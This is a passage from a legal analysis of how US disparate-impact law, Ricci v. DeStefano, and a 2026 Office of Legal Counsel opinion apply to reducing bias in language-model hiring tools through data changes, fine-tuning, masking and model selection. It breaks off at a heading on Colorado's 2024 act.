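A fairer alternative may also become apparent only after a model is in use. Suppose two models look equally fair during development, so the employer picks one at random, and data on later applicants shows that the other would have been fairer. Using the later data to find the employer liable would punish it for something it could not have known, but ignoring that data when deciding what the employer should do next would waste useful evidence. Laufer and colleagues do not resolve this conflict, but a court could reasonably use the earlier data to decide liability and all the data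 to choose a remedy.

#### Limits on what is possible

An employer might argue that it can't reduce the disparity without losing accuracy, because one group has a larger share of qualified applicants. Laufer and colleagues calculate when this is true. They measure a model's utility as U = TPR - λFPR, where TPR is the share of qualified people it accepts, FPR is the share of unqualified people it accepts, and λ is the weight on the second kind of error. Equal selection rates necessarily reduce utility only if the original model's utility is above

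U* = 1 - min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (b₁ - b₂).

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of qualified and unqualified people, and b₁ and b₂ are the shares of each group who are qualified, with b₁ greater than b₂.

Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people each, with 50% qualified in one and 40% in the other, and λ is 1. There are 900 qualified and 1,100 unqualified people, so U* = 1 - (1,000/1,100) × 0.10, or about 0.91. A tool that accepts 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified applicants has a utility of only 0.60, so in principle the employer could equalise selection rates without reducing the tool's utility.

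This disproves the claim that a trade-off is always necessary. It doesn't show that anyone can build the better model, because the calculation assumes complete knowledge of who is qualified.

Employers might also object that the search is too hard. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding a fairer model of equal utility is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case in a practical amount of time. But they show that, with full information about the population, a firm can efficiently get very close to the fairest possible model. The objection is therefore weak if courts ignore tiny improvements.

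They then tried a simple search on real data, retraining a model 100 times and keeping the version with the smallest gap in selection rates. On a dataset for predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year, resampling the training data narrowed the gap by an average of about one percentage point for one type of model and 4.5 points for another, without a significant loss of utility. With a third type, the gap narrowed by 1.7 points but utility fell. On a smaller credit dataset, where the original gap was tiny, the search made no significant difference.

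For the model type with the one-point improvement, the search chose the candidate that proved fairest on new data only 37% of the time. Black and colleagues suggest that if an employer rejected a fairer model, an applicant could use that model as evidence that the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative. This seems reasonable if the employer knew the model was fairer. But a careful employer will often reject a model that only later proves fairer, so the rejected model alone is weak evidence of refusal.

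#### When to stop

Hays and colleagues offer a stopping rule that addresses a possible objection to the duty to search, which is that there is always one more model to try. The firm states what it costs to train another model and how much it values a reduction in disparity, and it stops when the expected improvement is no longer worth the cost. Their method estimates an upper limit on that improvement from the models trained so far, so the firm can show a court why it stopped.

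If another model costs $100 and the firm values each percentage point of improvement in fairness at $10,000, it should stop searching once it expects the next model to improve fairness by less than 0.01 points. A court could also infer from when a firm stopped how little it valued fairness.

Hays and colleagues tested this with small models for income, employment and mortgage data. Disparity often varied by about 20% between models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. After about 60 models, each new one gained only hundredths of a percent. Training cost about $0.00004 per model, so 60 cost less than a cent. Hays and colleagues caution that firms with larger datasets would probably see less variation and pay more for each model.

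### Multiplicity in large language models

The basic argument applies to hiring tools of any size. A tool built on a language model makes mistakes, and another tool could make the same number of mistakes about different people. But the search is much more expensive if it involves pretraining. Training a model with 6.9 billion parameters would cost $50,000 by the earlier estimate, so training 60 versions would cost $3 million. The firm that values each percentage point at $10,000 would have to expect a five-point improvement to justify training one more version.

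Language models do show some multiplicity. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* tested 50 of them on six prediction tasks and found that they neither all behaved alike nor varied without limit. Changing the prompt also produced some variety from a single model. The models rarely all excluded the same person, whereas Bone and colleagues found that after post-training at least nine of ten models usually rejected the same 17.3% of applicants.

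The two studies used different tasks and definitions, which may explain much of the difference. Jo's *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that estimates of excess agreement between models can fall almost to zero when the analyst changes the baseline for how often independent models would agree. An expert who testifies that all language models make the same decisions, or that they differ widely, should therefore have to defend that baseline.

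Multiplicity may also shrink as models improve, because models that are right more often necessarily agree more often. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found this relationship in medical prediction. But hiring is less predictable than many tasks. A tool whose scores have a correlation of 0.40 with job performance leaves 84% of the variation in performance unexplained, so models still have plenty of room to differ.

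A less discriminatory language model probably exists in most cases. The duty to search for one is attractive for small models because the search is inexpensive, but for language models this is true only of later changes, such as fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) or a new prompt. Multiplicity also doesn't show which data change would help. Laufer and colleagues deliberately set aside challenges to the training dataset, and the differences that Hays and colleagues measured came from random retraining, so an applicant who proposes a different filter needs separate evidence of that filter's effect.

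### Changing the data

#### Relaxing or replacing a filter

A more precise filter is the easiest proposal to describe. A developer could add a second-stage classifier like the one from O'Brien and colleagues, or choose one of the three filters that Deas and colleagues found were no more likely to remove African American Language than mainstream English.

The evidence on these filters shows which text survives, but no published study seems to measure how relaxing a web filter changes selection rates. Relaxing one could worsen disparities. Trhlik and colleagues reduced stereotyping by removing toxic sentences, so putting such sentences back might increase it. An applicant who relied on document counts alone would probably fail for lack of proof.

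#### Adding or repeating text

A developer could instead give more weight to underrepresented text. After filtering, only about 0.08% of the documents in C4 were labeled as African American Language. Repeating each of them ten times would raise their share to about 0.8%. That could be enough to matter, since Tice and colleagues greatly changed their models' choices with synthetic text that made up about 1% of the data.

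But Tice and colleagues generated their text for the purpose, while much of the C4 text is a caricature of the dialect. Money would be better spent on permission to use transcripts of ordinary conversations, although collecting enough of them might be expensive.

The best measured result for added text comes from Trhlik and colleagues' experiment with gender-swapped sentences. But they measured stereotypes in small models, so an employer can't use the result to predict how many more women a hiring tool would select.

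#### Rebalancing post-training data

Post-training data is a more practical target. If training costs the same per token as it did for Tice and colleagues, training a model the size of theirs on Olmo-3's roughly 4 billion tokens of example conversations would cost about $360, so a developer could afford to test several versions of the data.

The evidence on older and disabled applicants also points to this stage, but nobody appears to have rebalanced the conversations and then repeated a hiring test. Rebalancing might undo some of the improvement in job matching that Bone and colleagues found there.

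#### Removing influential examples

An applicant might ask the developer to remove the training examples that caused the disparity. This would change much less of the data than a new filter, so the model's other abilities should suffer less. But someone has to find those examples first. In Nadkarni and colleagues' work on gender bias, the documents that standard methods identified did not fully explain the models' behaviour. The bias may come from many documents that each contribute a little, in which case removing a few hundred would not help much.

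#### Editing the data for a hiring tool

The clearest measured gain comes from the data used to build the hiring tool. Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Bias in LLMs*, trained tools to score synthetic résumés, each with a short biography and details such as education and experience. The dataset had two sets of scores, one fair and one deliberately lowered for women. A tool trained on the unfair scores learned to favour men without being given the applicants' gender, because it could infer gender from the biographies.

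The researchers then found the words that most influenced the tool's scores, and masked the names and gendered words among them. They also masked words that hinted at gender, such as "husband", and retrained the tool on the same unfair scores. The table shows the results for a shortlist of 500 applicants. The selection ratio compares women with men, and the last column gives the share of applicants with the best fair scores who made the shortlist.

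| How the tool was trained | Selection ratio | Best applicants found |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair scores | 0.44 | 71.2% |
| Unfair scores, gendered words masked | 0.97 | 75.4% |
| Unfair scores, adversarial training | 0.85 | 83.0% |
| Fair scores | 0.95 | 78.2% |

Masking almost removed the disparity and made the tool better at finding good applicants. An employer or vendor could copy this method fairly easily, because Peña and colleagues left the underlying language model, BERT, unchanged and trained only the scoring layers on top. Results with a second language model were similar.

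The gain in accuracy depends on knowing the fair scores. A real employer may have only its managers' ratings, and if those managers underrate women, a fairer tool will seem to predict performance less well. An applicant whose proposed alternative looks slightly worse should therefore question the ratings before conceding that it is less effective.

This experiment also tested masking under favourable conditions, because the researchers had planted a simple bias against women and used BERT, which is far smaller than current language models. It doesn't show that masking would remove a disparity that reflects differences in applicants' schools or careers, or one that comes from pretraining.

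### Leaving the data alone

Adversarial training, the third row of the table, leaves the data unchanged. While the tool learns to predict scores, a second program tries to infer each applicant's gender from the tool's internal representation, and training penalizes the tool for keeping information that helps the second program. This left a larger gap than masking but found more of the best applicants. Both alternatives improved on the original, so a court's choice between them would depend on how much it valued a smaller gap compared with finding more of the best applicants.

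Changing a prompt is much cheaper than changing the training data, but telling a model to be fair does not reliably reduce bias. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-4, 120 real résumés with varied names or pronouns. Overall, the models were 14.46% more likely to hire women than otherwise identical men, though most recommended lower pay for women. Neither asking for a fair and unbiased evaluation nor asking for reasons consistently reduced the gender differences. Asking for reasons also made the models up to 40% less likely to hire anyone, which could matter more to an employer than the change in bias.

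These models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may respond differently. Writing many prompts and measuring the disparity each one produces is better than trusting any instruction. Hays and colleagues note that their stopping rule would work for this too. An employer could compare prompts this way without the developer's help, but would need to test the chosen prompt on fresh résumés.

The employer can also change the cut-off. Suppose the scores of two groups follow the same bell curve, except that one group's average is 0.2 standard deviations lower. If the employer interviews the top 10% of the higher-scoring group, the same cut-off admits about 6.9% of the other, a ratio of 0.69. If it interviews the top half, the cut-off admits about 42% of the other, and the ratio rises to 0.84. The training data is the same in both cases, but the lower cut-off requires several times as many interviews.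 Using a different cut-off for each group would require fewer interviews but raises the question of whether the correction is itself discrimination.

An applicant who can choose would usually do better to propose one of these later changes than a new web filter, because they are easier to test and the employer can adopt them. But they may address only the disparity she can measure in one tool, while a flaw in the pretraining data continues to affect every other tool built on the model.

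### A worked comparison

Suppose a company uses a language model to rank applicants for a supervisor's job. The model recommends 78 Black applicants for every 100 white ones from groups of equal size, a selection ratio of 0.78. The model's validity, the correlation between its scores and job performance, is 0.40. An applicant's expert proposes three changes and tests each on new data. The figures are invented.

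| Option | Selection ratio | Validity | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current tool | 0.78 | 0.40 | | |
| Cheap fine-tuning | 0.86 | 0.40 | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Rebalanced training data | 0.93 | 0.37 | Probably fails | Probably succeeds |
| Full retraining at very high cost | 0.90 | 0.40 | Probably fails on cost | Probably fails on cost |

Fine-tuning easily qualifies as a less discriminatory alternative because it works equally well, costs little and brings eight more Black applicants onto the list for every 100 white ones. The company can't object that a disparity remains, because the statute requires only that an alternative have less disparate impact.

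Rebalancing does more for Black applicants but makes the tool slightly worse at predicting job performance. Suppose the company interviews the top 30% of scorers, whose scores average about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. With a validity of 0.40, their expected job performance is about 0.46 standard deviations above average (0.40 × 1.16). Rebalancing lowers the validity to 0.37 and their expected performance to about 0.43, so the company would lose about 7.5% of the tool's benefit.

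A court that requires equal effectiveness would probably reject rebalancing because it lowers the tool's validity from 0.40 to 0.37. The applicant could reply that the loss may not be real. If the expert tested the tool on 400 workers, each validity estimate has a standard error of about 0.04, so a difference of 0.03 could be noise. The Upstart monitor's approach would support her. But she has the burden of proof, and failing to detect a difference doesn't prove there is none. She has a much better case on the lenient reading, because 0.37 is arguably comparable to 0.40 and the disparity shrinks by more than two thirds.

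Full retraining keeps the validity at 0.40, so the dispute is about cost. The four justices in *Watson* treated cost as relevant to whether an alternative is equally effective, and even a court that followed *Lorillard* might hesitate to order a very expensive change when fine-tuning achieves two thirds of the improvement. If the developer was about to train a new version anyway, the only extra cost would be that of using different data, and full retraining might then be an available alternative on either reading.

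The applicant should therefore propose fine-tuning, even though rebalancing would help her group more. If neither side tries fine-tuning before trial, she loses at the third step under current law. Under Black and colleagues' proposal, the company would probably lose at the second step, because it would have to explain why it never tried something so cheap. If the company adopts the fine-tuned model as soon as she proposes it, later applicants would benefit, but she might get nothing because the company can argue that it never refused.

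## When correcting the data may itself be discrimination

Suppose the company in the last example adopts the fine-tuned model, which raises the selection ratio from 0.78 to 0.86. It has 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants and can interview 534 of them. The old model would have picked 300 white and 234 Black applicants, and the new one picks 287 and 247. Thirteen fewer white applicants get an interview, and the company changed models because of how the results differed by race. A white applicant who missed out could argue she lost her place because of her race.

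A developer has to pay attention to race to reduce a racial disparity, and to sex to reduce a gap between men and women. But Title VII forbids employers to treat people differently because of either. If acting on group results counts as disparate treatment, a developer might break the law whether or not it corrects its training data.

### The New Haven firefighters

The leading case on this problem is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave 118 firefighters examinations for promotion to lieutenant and captain. On the lieutenant examination, 25 of 43 white candidates passed (58%), as did 6 of 19 Black candidates (32%) and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates (20%). The city could promote only from the top of the list, so no Black candidate was eligible for the existing vacancies at either rank. The city feared a disparate-impact suit and threw out the results.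 Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued.

In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 for firefighters who sued New Haven for discarding the results of a promotion exam. The Court held that the city had committed disparate treatment by discarding the results because of the race of the people who did well. An employer can justify such a step as a way to avoid disparate-impact liability only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable.

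A gap in pass rates alone doesn't meet that standard, because an employer may lawfully keep a job-related test that has a disparate impact. New Haven also needed strong evidence that its examinations weren't job related, or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with less impact, but the Court found no such evidence.

The Court added that Title VII does not stop an employer from considering, before it gives a test, how to make it fair to people of every race. It also stressed that the firefighters had studied for months, relying on the announced rules. A developer that improves its data before anyone applies is therefore in a better legal position than New Haven was.

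After New Haven obeyed the ruling and used the results, a Black firefighter, Michael Briscoe, sued the city over how much the written examination counted. In 2011 an appeals court let his disparate-impact claim go ahead.

The company that switched to the fine-tuned model has better evidence than New Haven had. The gap between its selection rates under the old model was about 3.3 standard errors, and it had found an alternative that predicted performance equally well. Those facts are most of what an applicant would have to prove to win a disparate-impact case. The rebalanced model from the same example predicted performance slightly less well, so the company would have a weaker basis for choosing it. The test in *Ricci* is therefore easiest to meet when the correction does not reduce accuracy.

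### Who can object

The white applicant has to meet the same standard of proof as a Black applicant. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), a heterosexual woman said that her employer had passed her over for a promotion in favor of a lesbian colleague and then given her own job to a gay man. The lower courts required members of majority groups to show "background circumstances" suggesting that their employer was unusual in discriminating against the majority. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this extra requirement because Title VII protects every individual equally.

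*Ames* concerned disparate treatment, but the Office of Legal Counsel argues that the Court's reasoning applies equally to disparate impact, and that white and male applicants can bring impact claims too. Some scholars disagree, but the Office has support in *Griggs*, where the Court wrote that Congress had forbidden preferences for any group, "minority or majority".

The equal-treatment objection is much weaker for age and disability. In *General Dynamics v. Cline* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the federal age statute doesn't forbid employers from favouring older workers over younger ones. The Americans with Disabilities Act doesn't allow suits by people who say they were discriminated against for not having a disability. A developer could therefore rebalance its post-training data to help older or disabled applicants with little risk of a federal suit from younger or non-disabled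 ones. The evidence of harm from post-training is also clearest for older and disabled people.

### Four responses to a disparity

For race and sex, much depends on what the developer or employer actually does. It might:

1. measure the model's outcomes by group;
2. add text so that the model covers a group's language or experience better;
3. compare several models and choose one partly because of its outcomes by group;
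4. adjust individual applicants' scores according to their group.

#### Measuring outcomes

Measuring outcomes by group is the safest response, because it changes nobody's chances. In *Ricci*, the city's mistake was discarding the results, not calculating the pass rates. The Office of Legal Counsel complains that employers have to study the racial effects of nearly everything they do to learn whether the federal guidelines on selection tests apply to them, but it doesn't say such studies are illegal.

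Measuring results by race creates evidence, because a firm that knows those results can't easily claim that race had nothing to do with what it did next. A firm that avoids testing for this reason could still be liable for a disparate impact it never measured.

#### Adding text for coverage

Suppose a developer pays for transcripts of conversations in African American English because its model misreads applicants who write in that dialect. The developer has sorted text rather than people, and the finished model applies the same process to every applicant. This looks like the sort of design decision that *Ricci* permits.

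The developer's purpose could still create legal risk. The Office of Legal Counsel considers even a race-neutral step to be intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026) warns that a court could apply *Ricci* to an employer that retrains a model on reweighted data to narrow a racial gap.

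The two purposes would leave different records. An engineer who adds transcripts until the model understands dialect as well as standard English is fixing an error. If she keeps adding them until the selection ratio reaches 0.90, she is aiming at a racial result. Fixing the error is much easier to defend, and the developer would probably want to do it for other reasons.

#### Choosing among models

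Scholars disagree most about choosing a model for its group outcomes. In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), Pauline Kim argues that removing bias in this way does not classify anyone by race. No applicant has a right to be judged by a particular flawed model, and everyone who applies after the new model is adopted is judged by that same model. If she is right, courts should not apply strict scrutiny, the constitutional test that allows a government to use race only if the use is narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose.

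Ho and Xiang are more pessimistic in *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020), where they think courts will probably treat most fairness methods as affirmative action. They see more hope in the government contracting cases, which let a public body use race to remedy its own past discrimination. But a developer would then have to show how much of the disparity past discrimination had caused, and few could do that for a model trained on web pages.

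In *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020), Bent accepts the label of affirmative action but concludes that both Title VII and the Constitution leave room for it. The constitutional half of his argument is weaker now because the Supreme Court ended race-conscious university admissions in 2023. The Court's decisions allowing private employers some voluntary affirmative action, beginning with *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), still stand, although the Office of Legal Counsel doubts that they would survive today.

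Kim's conclusion seems right for a choice between equally accurate models, because under the statute an employer can lose a disparate-impact case by refusing a less discriminatory alternative. The employer can't know which alternative is less discriminatory without comparing group outcomes, so if acting on that comparison were always illegal, employers would have to break the law to satisfy the third step of the test. This argument doesn't cover choosing a model that is clearly less accurate. Banks and colleagues use that case in one of their warnings, and there the employer is giving up accuracy to get a different racial result.

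The timing of a model change also matters. An employer that changes models between recruitment rounds is designing its next test, but one that scores applicants, dislikes the racial mix and rescores them with another model is doing much the same as New Haven did. Employers that receive applications continuously may find it hard to tell which they are doing, so it would be prudent to set the date of a change in advance.

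#### Adjusting individual scores

Congress has settled most of the law on adjusting scores. In the 1980s the federal employment service converted job seekers' aptitude scores into percentiles within their own racial group, so people of different races could receive different percentiles for the same raw score. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits adjusting scores on employment-related tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A résumé ranking probably counts as such a test. A separate cut-off for each group is therefore the one option the employer in the previous section should rule out, even though it would have saved many interviews.

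In *Ricci* the Court showed that this ban can also cover changes that look neutral. It considered a suggestion that New Haven group similar scores into bands, and said that adopting bands after seeing the results, to make minority candidates' scores look higher, would have violated the ban.

A model that uses race to make its predictions more accurate is a harder case. For example, a gap in employment might predict poor performance in one racial group but not in another. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Hellman argues that the law restricts using race for accuracy less than developers assume. Her argument is a reasonable reading of equal protection law, but it fits hiring poorly. A tool that gives two applicants with identical work histories different scores because of their race comes very close to what Congress banned. Adversarial training is easier to defend because the tool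 uses group labels only during training, not when it scores applicants.

### The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion

On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, answered a request from Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC. She had asked whether the disparate-impact provisions of Title VII are constitutional as currently interpreted. The Office said that they are not. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

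1. The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, but it doesn't forbid neutral laws that happen to have unequal results.
2. The government also may not require or pressure private employers to discriminate.
3. Nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group.
4. Employers that face liability for effects alone will therefore change their practices until the racial results look right, which is itself discrimination.
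5. Courts should read a statute so as to avoid serious constitutional problems if the words allow it.

The Office concludes that disparate impact should serve only as an "evidentiary tool" for exposing practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. It takes that phrase from Justice Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci*, where he predicted a "war" between disparate impact and equal protection. The Court left open whether even a strong basis in evidence would satisfy the Constitution.

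#### The use of *Callais*

The Office's main new authority is *Louisiana v. Callais*, a voting case that the Supreme Court decided in April 2026. Louisiana had drawn a second majority-Black congressional district after lower courts found that a map with only one probably diluted Black votes. Congress had amended the Voting Rights Act in 1982 so that voters could win by proving discriminatory results. In *Callais* the Court held that the amended section imposes liability only when the circumstances support a strong inference of intentional discrimination. Justice Kagan objected in dissent that the majority was turning an effects test into a purpose test. Five weeks later, in an order in another voting case, the Court referred to "our colorblind Constitution".

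The Office proposes to update *Griggs* the way the Court updated its voting precedents. Banks and colleagues note that *Callais* does not by its own terms affect Title VII, but they fear that its reasoning will spread. If Congress's very clear instruction on voting could not justify attention to racial effects, they see little reason to think other statutes could.

There are good reasons to distinguish the two. In *Callais* the Court tied its reading to the Fifteenth Amendment, which forbids intentional discrimination in voting, whereas Congress can also regulate private employers under its commerce power. And unlike a state that draws a majority-Black district, an employer that drops a useless test doesn't sort anyone by race.

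#### Three limits on liability

The Office would narrow each step of the test, and argues that all three limits are necessary to save the statute.

The first limit is the lenient reading of business necessity described earlier. The Office adds a presumption that common selection methods are job related, including aptitude tests, background checks and high school graduation requirements. The Court struck down two of these methods, aptitude tests and a diploma requirement, in *Griggs*. The Office responds that *Griggs* involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination, since the company introduced its new tests on the day Title VII took effect. But the Court's decision assumed that nobody had proved such an intention. An employer would surely argue that a résumé-ranking tool should also be presumed job related.

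The second limit is robust causality, which plaintiffs would have to support with specific facts in their first complaint. This would make claims about training data much harder to pursue. Mobley survived a motion to dismiss partly on general evidence, but a judge who followed the Office might want facts about the effect of one particular practice, which the applicant usually can't get until the case is under way.

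The third limit is that, under the Office's reading, the applicant loses if the cost or effectiveness of her alternative is "reasonably debatable". In the worked comparison, only the cheap fine-tuning would meet this standard. The Office reasons that an employer with no good reason to refuse such an alternative probably wanted the disparity.

The Office's opinion treats a neutral change as discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, yet it still holds employers liable for refusing an equally effective alternative with less racial impact. These positions are in tension, since an employer that adopts the alternative when an applicant demands it is changing its practice because of that impact. To be consistent, the Office would have to accept that an employer may sometimes choose the less discriminatory of two equally good models.

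The Office also found two sets of EEOC rules unlawful. One is the 1978 guidelines' system for validating tests, which lists 34 essential items of documentation for a study comparing scores with job performance. The other encouraged voluntary affirmative action. The Office did not address age discrimination, because the Constitution doesn't treat age as it treats race.

#### What authority it has

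The opinion does not bind courts or change any statute or precedent. Jackson Walker's *Disparate Impact Under Fire* describes it as legal advice to the executive branch and says judges owe it no deference. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* says it binds only the EEOC, which asked for it, while National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) says it binds all federal agencies. Agencies customarily treat the Office's opinions as controlling, so the broader description is probably closer to how they will behave. A later administration could withdraw the opinion.

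The Justice Department went further in its announcement and said businesses can use tests generally related to job performance without fearing that different outcomes alone will violate Title VII. That is poor advice for any employer that a private applicant might sue.

#### Replies

Kim and Olatunde Johnson published a response in November 2026, and its abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). They argue that the Office misdescribes the disparate impact test, which does not require racial proportionality, and that the Office offers no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate. They also argue that the statute expressly provides for disparate impact claims and that Congress had the power to enact it.

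The Office relies on Heriot's *Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Makes Almost Everything Presumptively Illegal* (2020) for the claim that nearly every job qualification has a disparate impact on some group. That may be true, but it doesn't follow that employers face liability for nearly every qualification, because showing a disparity is only the first step of the test. Some employers may still prefer quotas to lawsuits, a concern the Court has had since *Wards Cove*, but the Office doesn't say how many do.

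The text of the 1991 Act is another difficulty for the Office. Congress made it unlawful to use a practice that "causes a disparate impact" unless the employer can justify it, and did not mention intention in that provision. A separate provision on damages distinguishes intentional discrimination from practices that are unlawful because of their disparate impact, so it is hard to read disparate impact as merely a way to prove intentional discrimination.

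Supporters think the Supreme Court is ready to agree with the Office anyway. *The Volokh Conspiracy*, a legal blog at Reason (2026), argued on the day of the opinion that the question Scalia raised is now "primed for resolution" before a very different Court. That prediction about the justices isn't unreasonable after *Callais*.

### What remains enforceable

The opinion is part of a campaign that began with Executive Order 14281 in April 2025. In it, President Trump told agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", to reconsider pending cases and settlements that relied on it, and to explore whether federal law could override state disparate-impact laws. These measures mostly limit what the government will do. Private suits depend on statutes and court decisions, so the availability of disparate-impact claims varies by area of law.

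| Area | Federal agencies | Private disparate-impact suits |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | The EEOC's chair has welcomed the narrow reading | Available under Title VII |
| Housing | HUD has proposed to remove its regulations | Available under *Inclusive Communities* |
| Credit | The government denies that the credit statute allows these claims | Doubtful |
| Federally funded programmes | Several departments have rescinded their rules | Unavailable since *Sandoval* |

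In employment, an applicant must first file a charge with the EEOC, but she can sue even if the agency takes no action. The EEOC has been removing guidance that helped such claims. A Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) post dated 2 July lists the rescission of its affirmative-action guidance. *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (Colvin, 2026) reports that the commission also voted in October to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records. An employment lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* pointed out that private claims continue and that the 1978 guidelines were still in force. The EEOC now plans to rescind those guidelines.

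The first Trump administration also tried to narrow HUD's rule in 2020, but a federal court in Massachusetts blocked the change before it took effect, according to NCLC (2026), which opposes the new proposal. In a case brought by private plaintiffs, a federal appeals court upheld a jury's verdict that a mortgage lender was liable for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act, according to Orrick's *Mortgage lender files writ of cert. with SCOTUS* (2025). Orrick's *U.S. Supreme Court denies certiorari in discrimination case* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear the lender's appeal in January 2026. The verdict therefore stands, though the refusal sets no precedent.

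Credit applicants are in the weakest position of those who can still try to sue. On 12 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in a second opinion that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act creates no disparate-impact liability. The Office noted that the Supreme Court has never said otherwise, and complained that businesses spend millions of dollars a year checking neutral conduct for unequal effects. Because Regulation B no longer includes the effects test, applicants can rely only on the statute. Private disparate-impact suits against programmes that receive federal money were already impossible, so the Justice Department's rule of December 2025 removed the only means of enforcement.

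#### In the courts

No court appears to have adopted or rejected the Office's reading of Title VII in the six months since June. A court may do so soon, since Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) expects defendants to use the Office's arguments.

The Supreme Court agreed on 19 October to hear a related case, *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education*. *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (Balingit, 2026) reports that a group of Maryland parents say the county designed its admissions rules for four selective middle schools to admit more Black and Latino children at the expense of Asian American ones. The rules don't mention race. *Supreme Court Will Hear Case on "Facially Neutral" Discrimination Against Asian Students* (Somin, 2026) explains that the lower court held that the parents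 had no case, whatever the county's purpose, because Asian American children's share of the places was at least as high as their share of the applicants. The justices will decide whether a targeted group must show this kind of harm to the group as a whole.

At the company that switched models, white people were half of the applicants and still received 287 of the 534 interviews, or about 54%, after the switch. Under the lower court's rule, they would have suffered no disparate impact. If the Supreme Court rejects that rule, a group could challenge a neutral choice that someone made to reduce its share, even if the group still did better than average. The case concerns a public body and the Constitution, so it wouldn't directly decide what private employers may do. But Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* reports that it could affect employment law, and a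 broad ruling would make choosing a model for its group outcomes much riskier.

### A model that favours a minority group

Suppose post-training leaves a model slightly more likely to recommend applicants with Black names, as it apparently did in several of the models tested earlier. An employer uses the model to rank accountants and rejects a white applicant. Her expert changes only the name on her résumé, to a Black name, and the model recommends her.

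She could sue the employer for disparate treatment. The test with the changed name is good evidence that race affected the result, but she also has to prove that the employer intended to discriminate. An employer that didn't know the model responded to names can say it intended only to find good accountants. She can reply that an employer is responsible for a recruiter who prefers one race, and that giving the recruiter's job to software should make no difference. Courts haven't settled this. Her case is much stronger if the employer had seen an audit showing the preference and kept using the tool. If she proves intent, the employer can't use business necessity as a defence.

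The plaintiff could also sue the developer. Under Title VII, the developer would have to be the employer's agent, as in *Mobley*. She could avoid that requirement by suing under 42 U.S.C. 1981, which forbids racial discrimination in making contracts and isn't limited to employers. She would then have to prove that the developer intended to discriminate and that she would have succeeded but for her race.

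The claim would then depend on why the developer chose its data. If it wrote post-training examples so that Black applicants would come out ahead, the plaintiff could use the developer's own records to prove the claim. If it wanted the model to speak respectfully about minorities, and the hiring preference was an accident, the plaintiff would probably lose. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court held that discriminatory purpose means choosing a course because of its effect on a group, not merely in spite of it.

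A disparate-impact claim wouldn't require proof of intent, but the numbers may not support it. Suppose the model recommends 30% of white applicants and 25% of Black applicants, and would recommend only 22% of Black applicants if it ignored names. White applicants still do better, so they can't complain about the tool's overall results. A white applicant could instead challenge the model's response to names, but a court would have to accept that one influence inside a model is a practice the employer uses. Black applicants could also bring an impact claim over the remaining five-point gap, so the employer could face that claim as well as a white applicant's disparate-treatment claim over the same model.

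Losing a treatment claim costs a company more than losing an impact claim. Someone who proves intentional discrimination can recover compensatory and punitive damages, up to $300,000 under Title VII for the largest employers and without a cap under section 1981. A successful impact claim brings only remedies such as back pay and a court order. A cautious company may therefore worry more about correcting its data too much than too little.

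Federal priorities also favor the white applicant's disparate-treatment claim. The EEOC can bring a case itself, and that claim fits its current view of the law much better than the Black applicants' disparate-impact claim does. Asian Americans Advancing Justice – AAJC's *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"* (2026) maintains that employers must still address practices with unjustified impacts. That is correct as long as private applicants can sue.

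An employer can reduce the risk of a claim from the white applicant by removing names before the model reads the résumés. This treats all applicants alike and needs no racial target. But in the example, it would also lower the share of Black applicants whom the model recommends from 25% to 22%. The selection ratio would fall from 0.83 to 0.73, which would strengthen the Black applicants' impact claim. The employer would then have to justify whatever else in the résumés produces the gap.

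## State and European laws on data and testing

An employer that removes names from résumés learns how the change affects each group only if someone compares the tool's results with and without the names. Disparate-impact law makes the employer liable for an unjustified result, so testing is sensible, but the law doesn't require it. Some newer laws impose duties that apply before any decision is made, such as describing the training data or examining it for bias.

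Liability for outcomes and a duty to examine data create different risks for a developer choosing a filter. Suppose the developer can either delete every page that contains a listed word, or have a classifier check those pages and keep the harmless ones. Under liability for outcomes, it may choose the cruder word filter without checking what is removed, and it pays only if someone later proves harm. Under a duty to examine data, failing to check breaks the law even if the filter harms nobody, but a developer that checks carefully and still misses a problem may have met the duty.

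### Colorado's 2024 act

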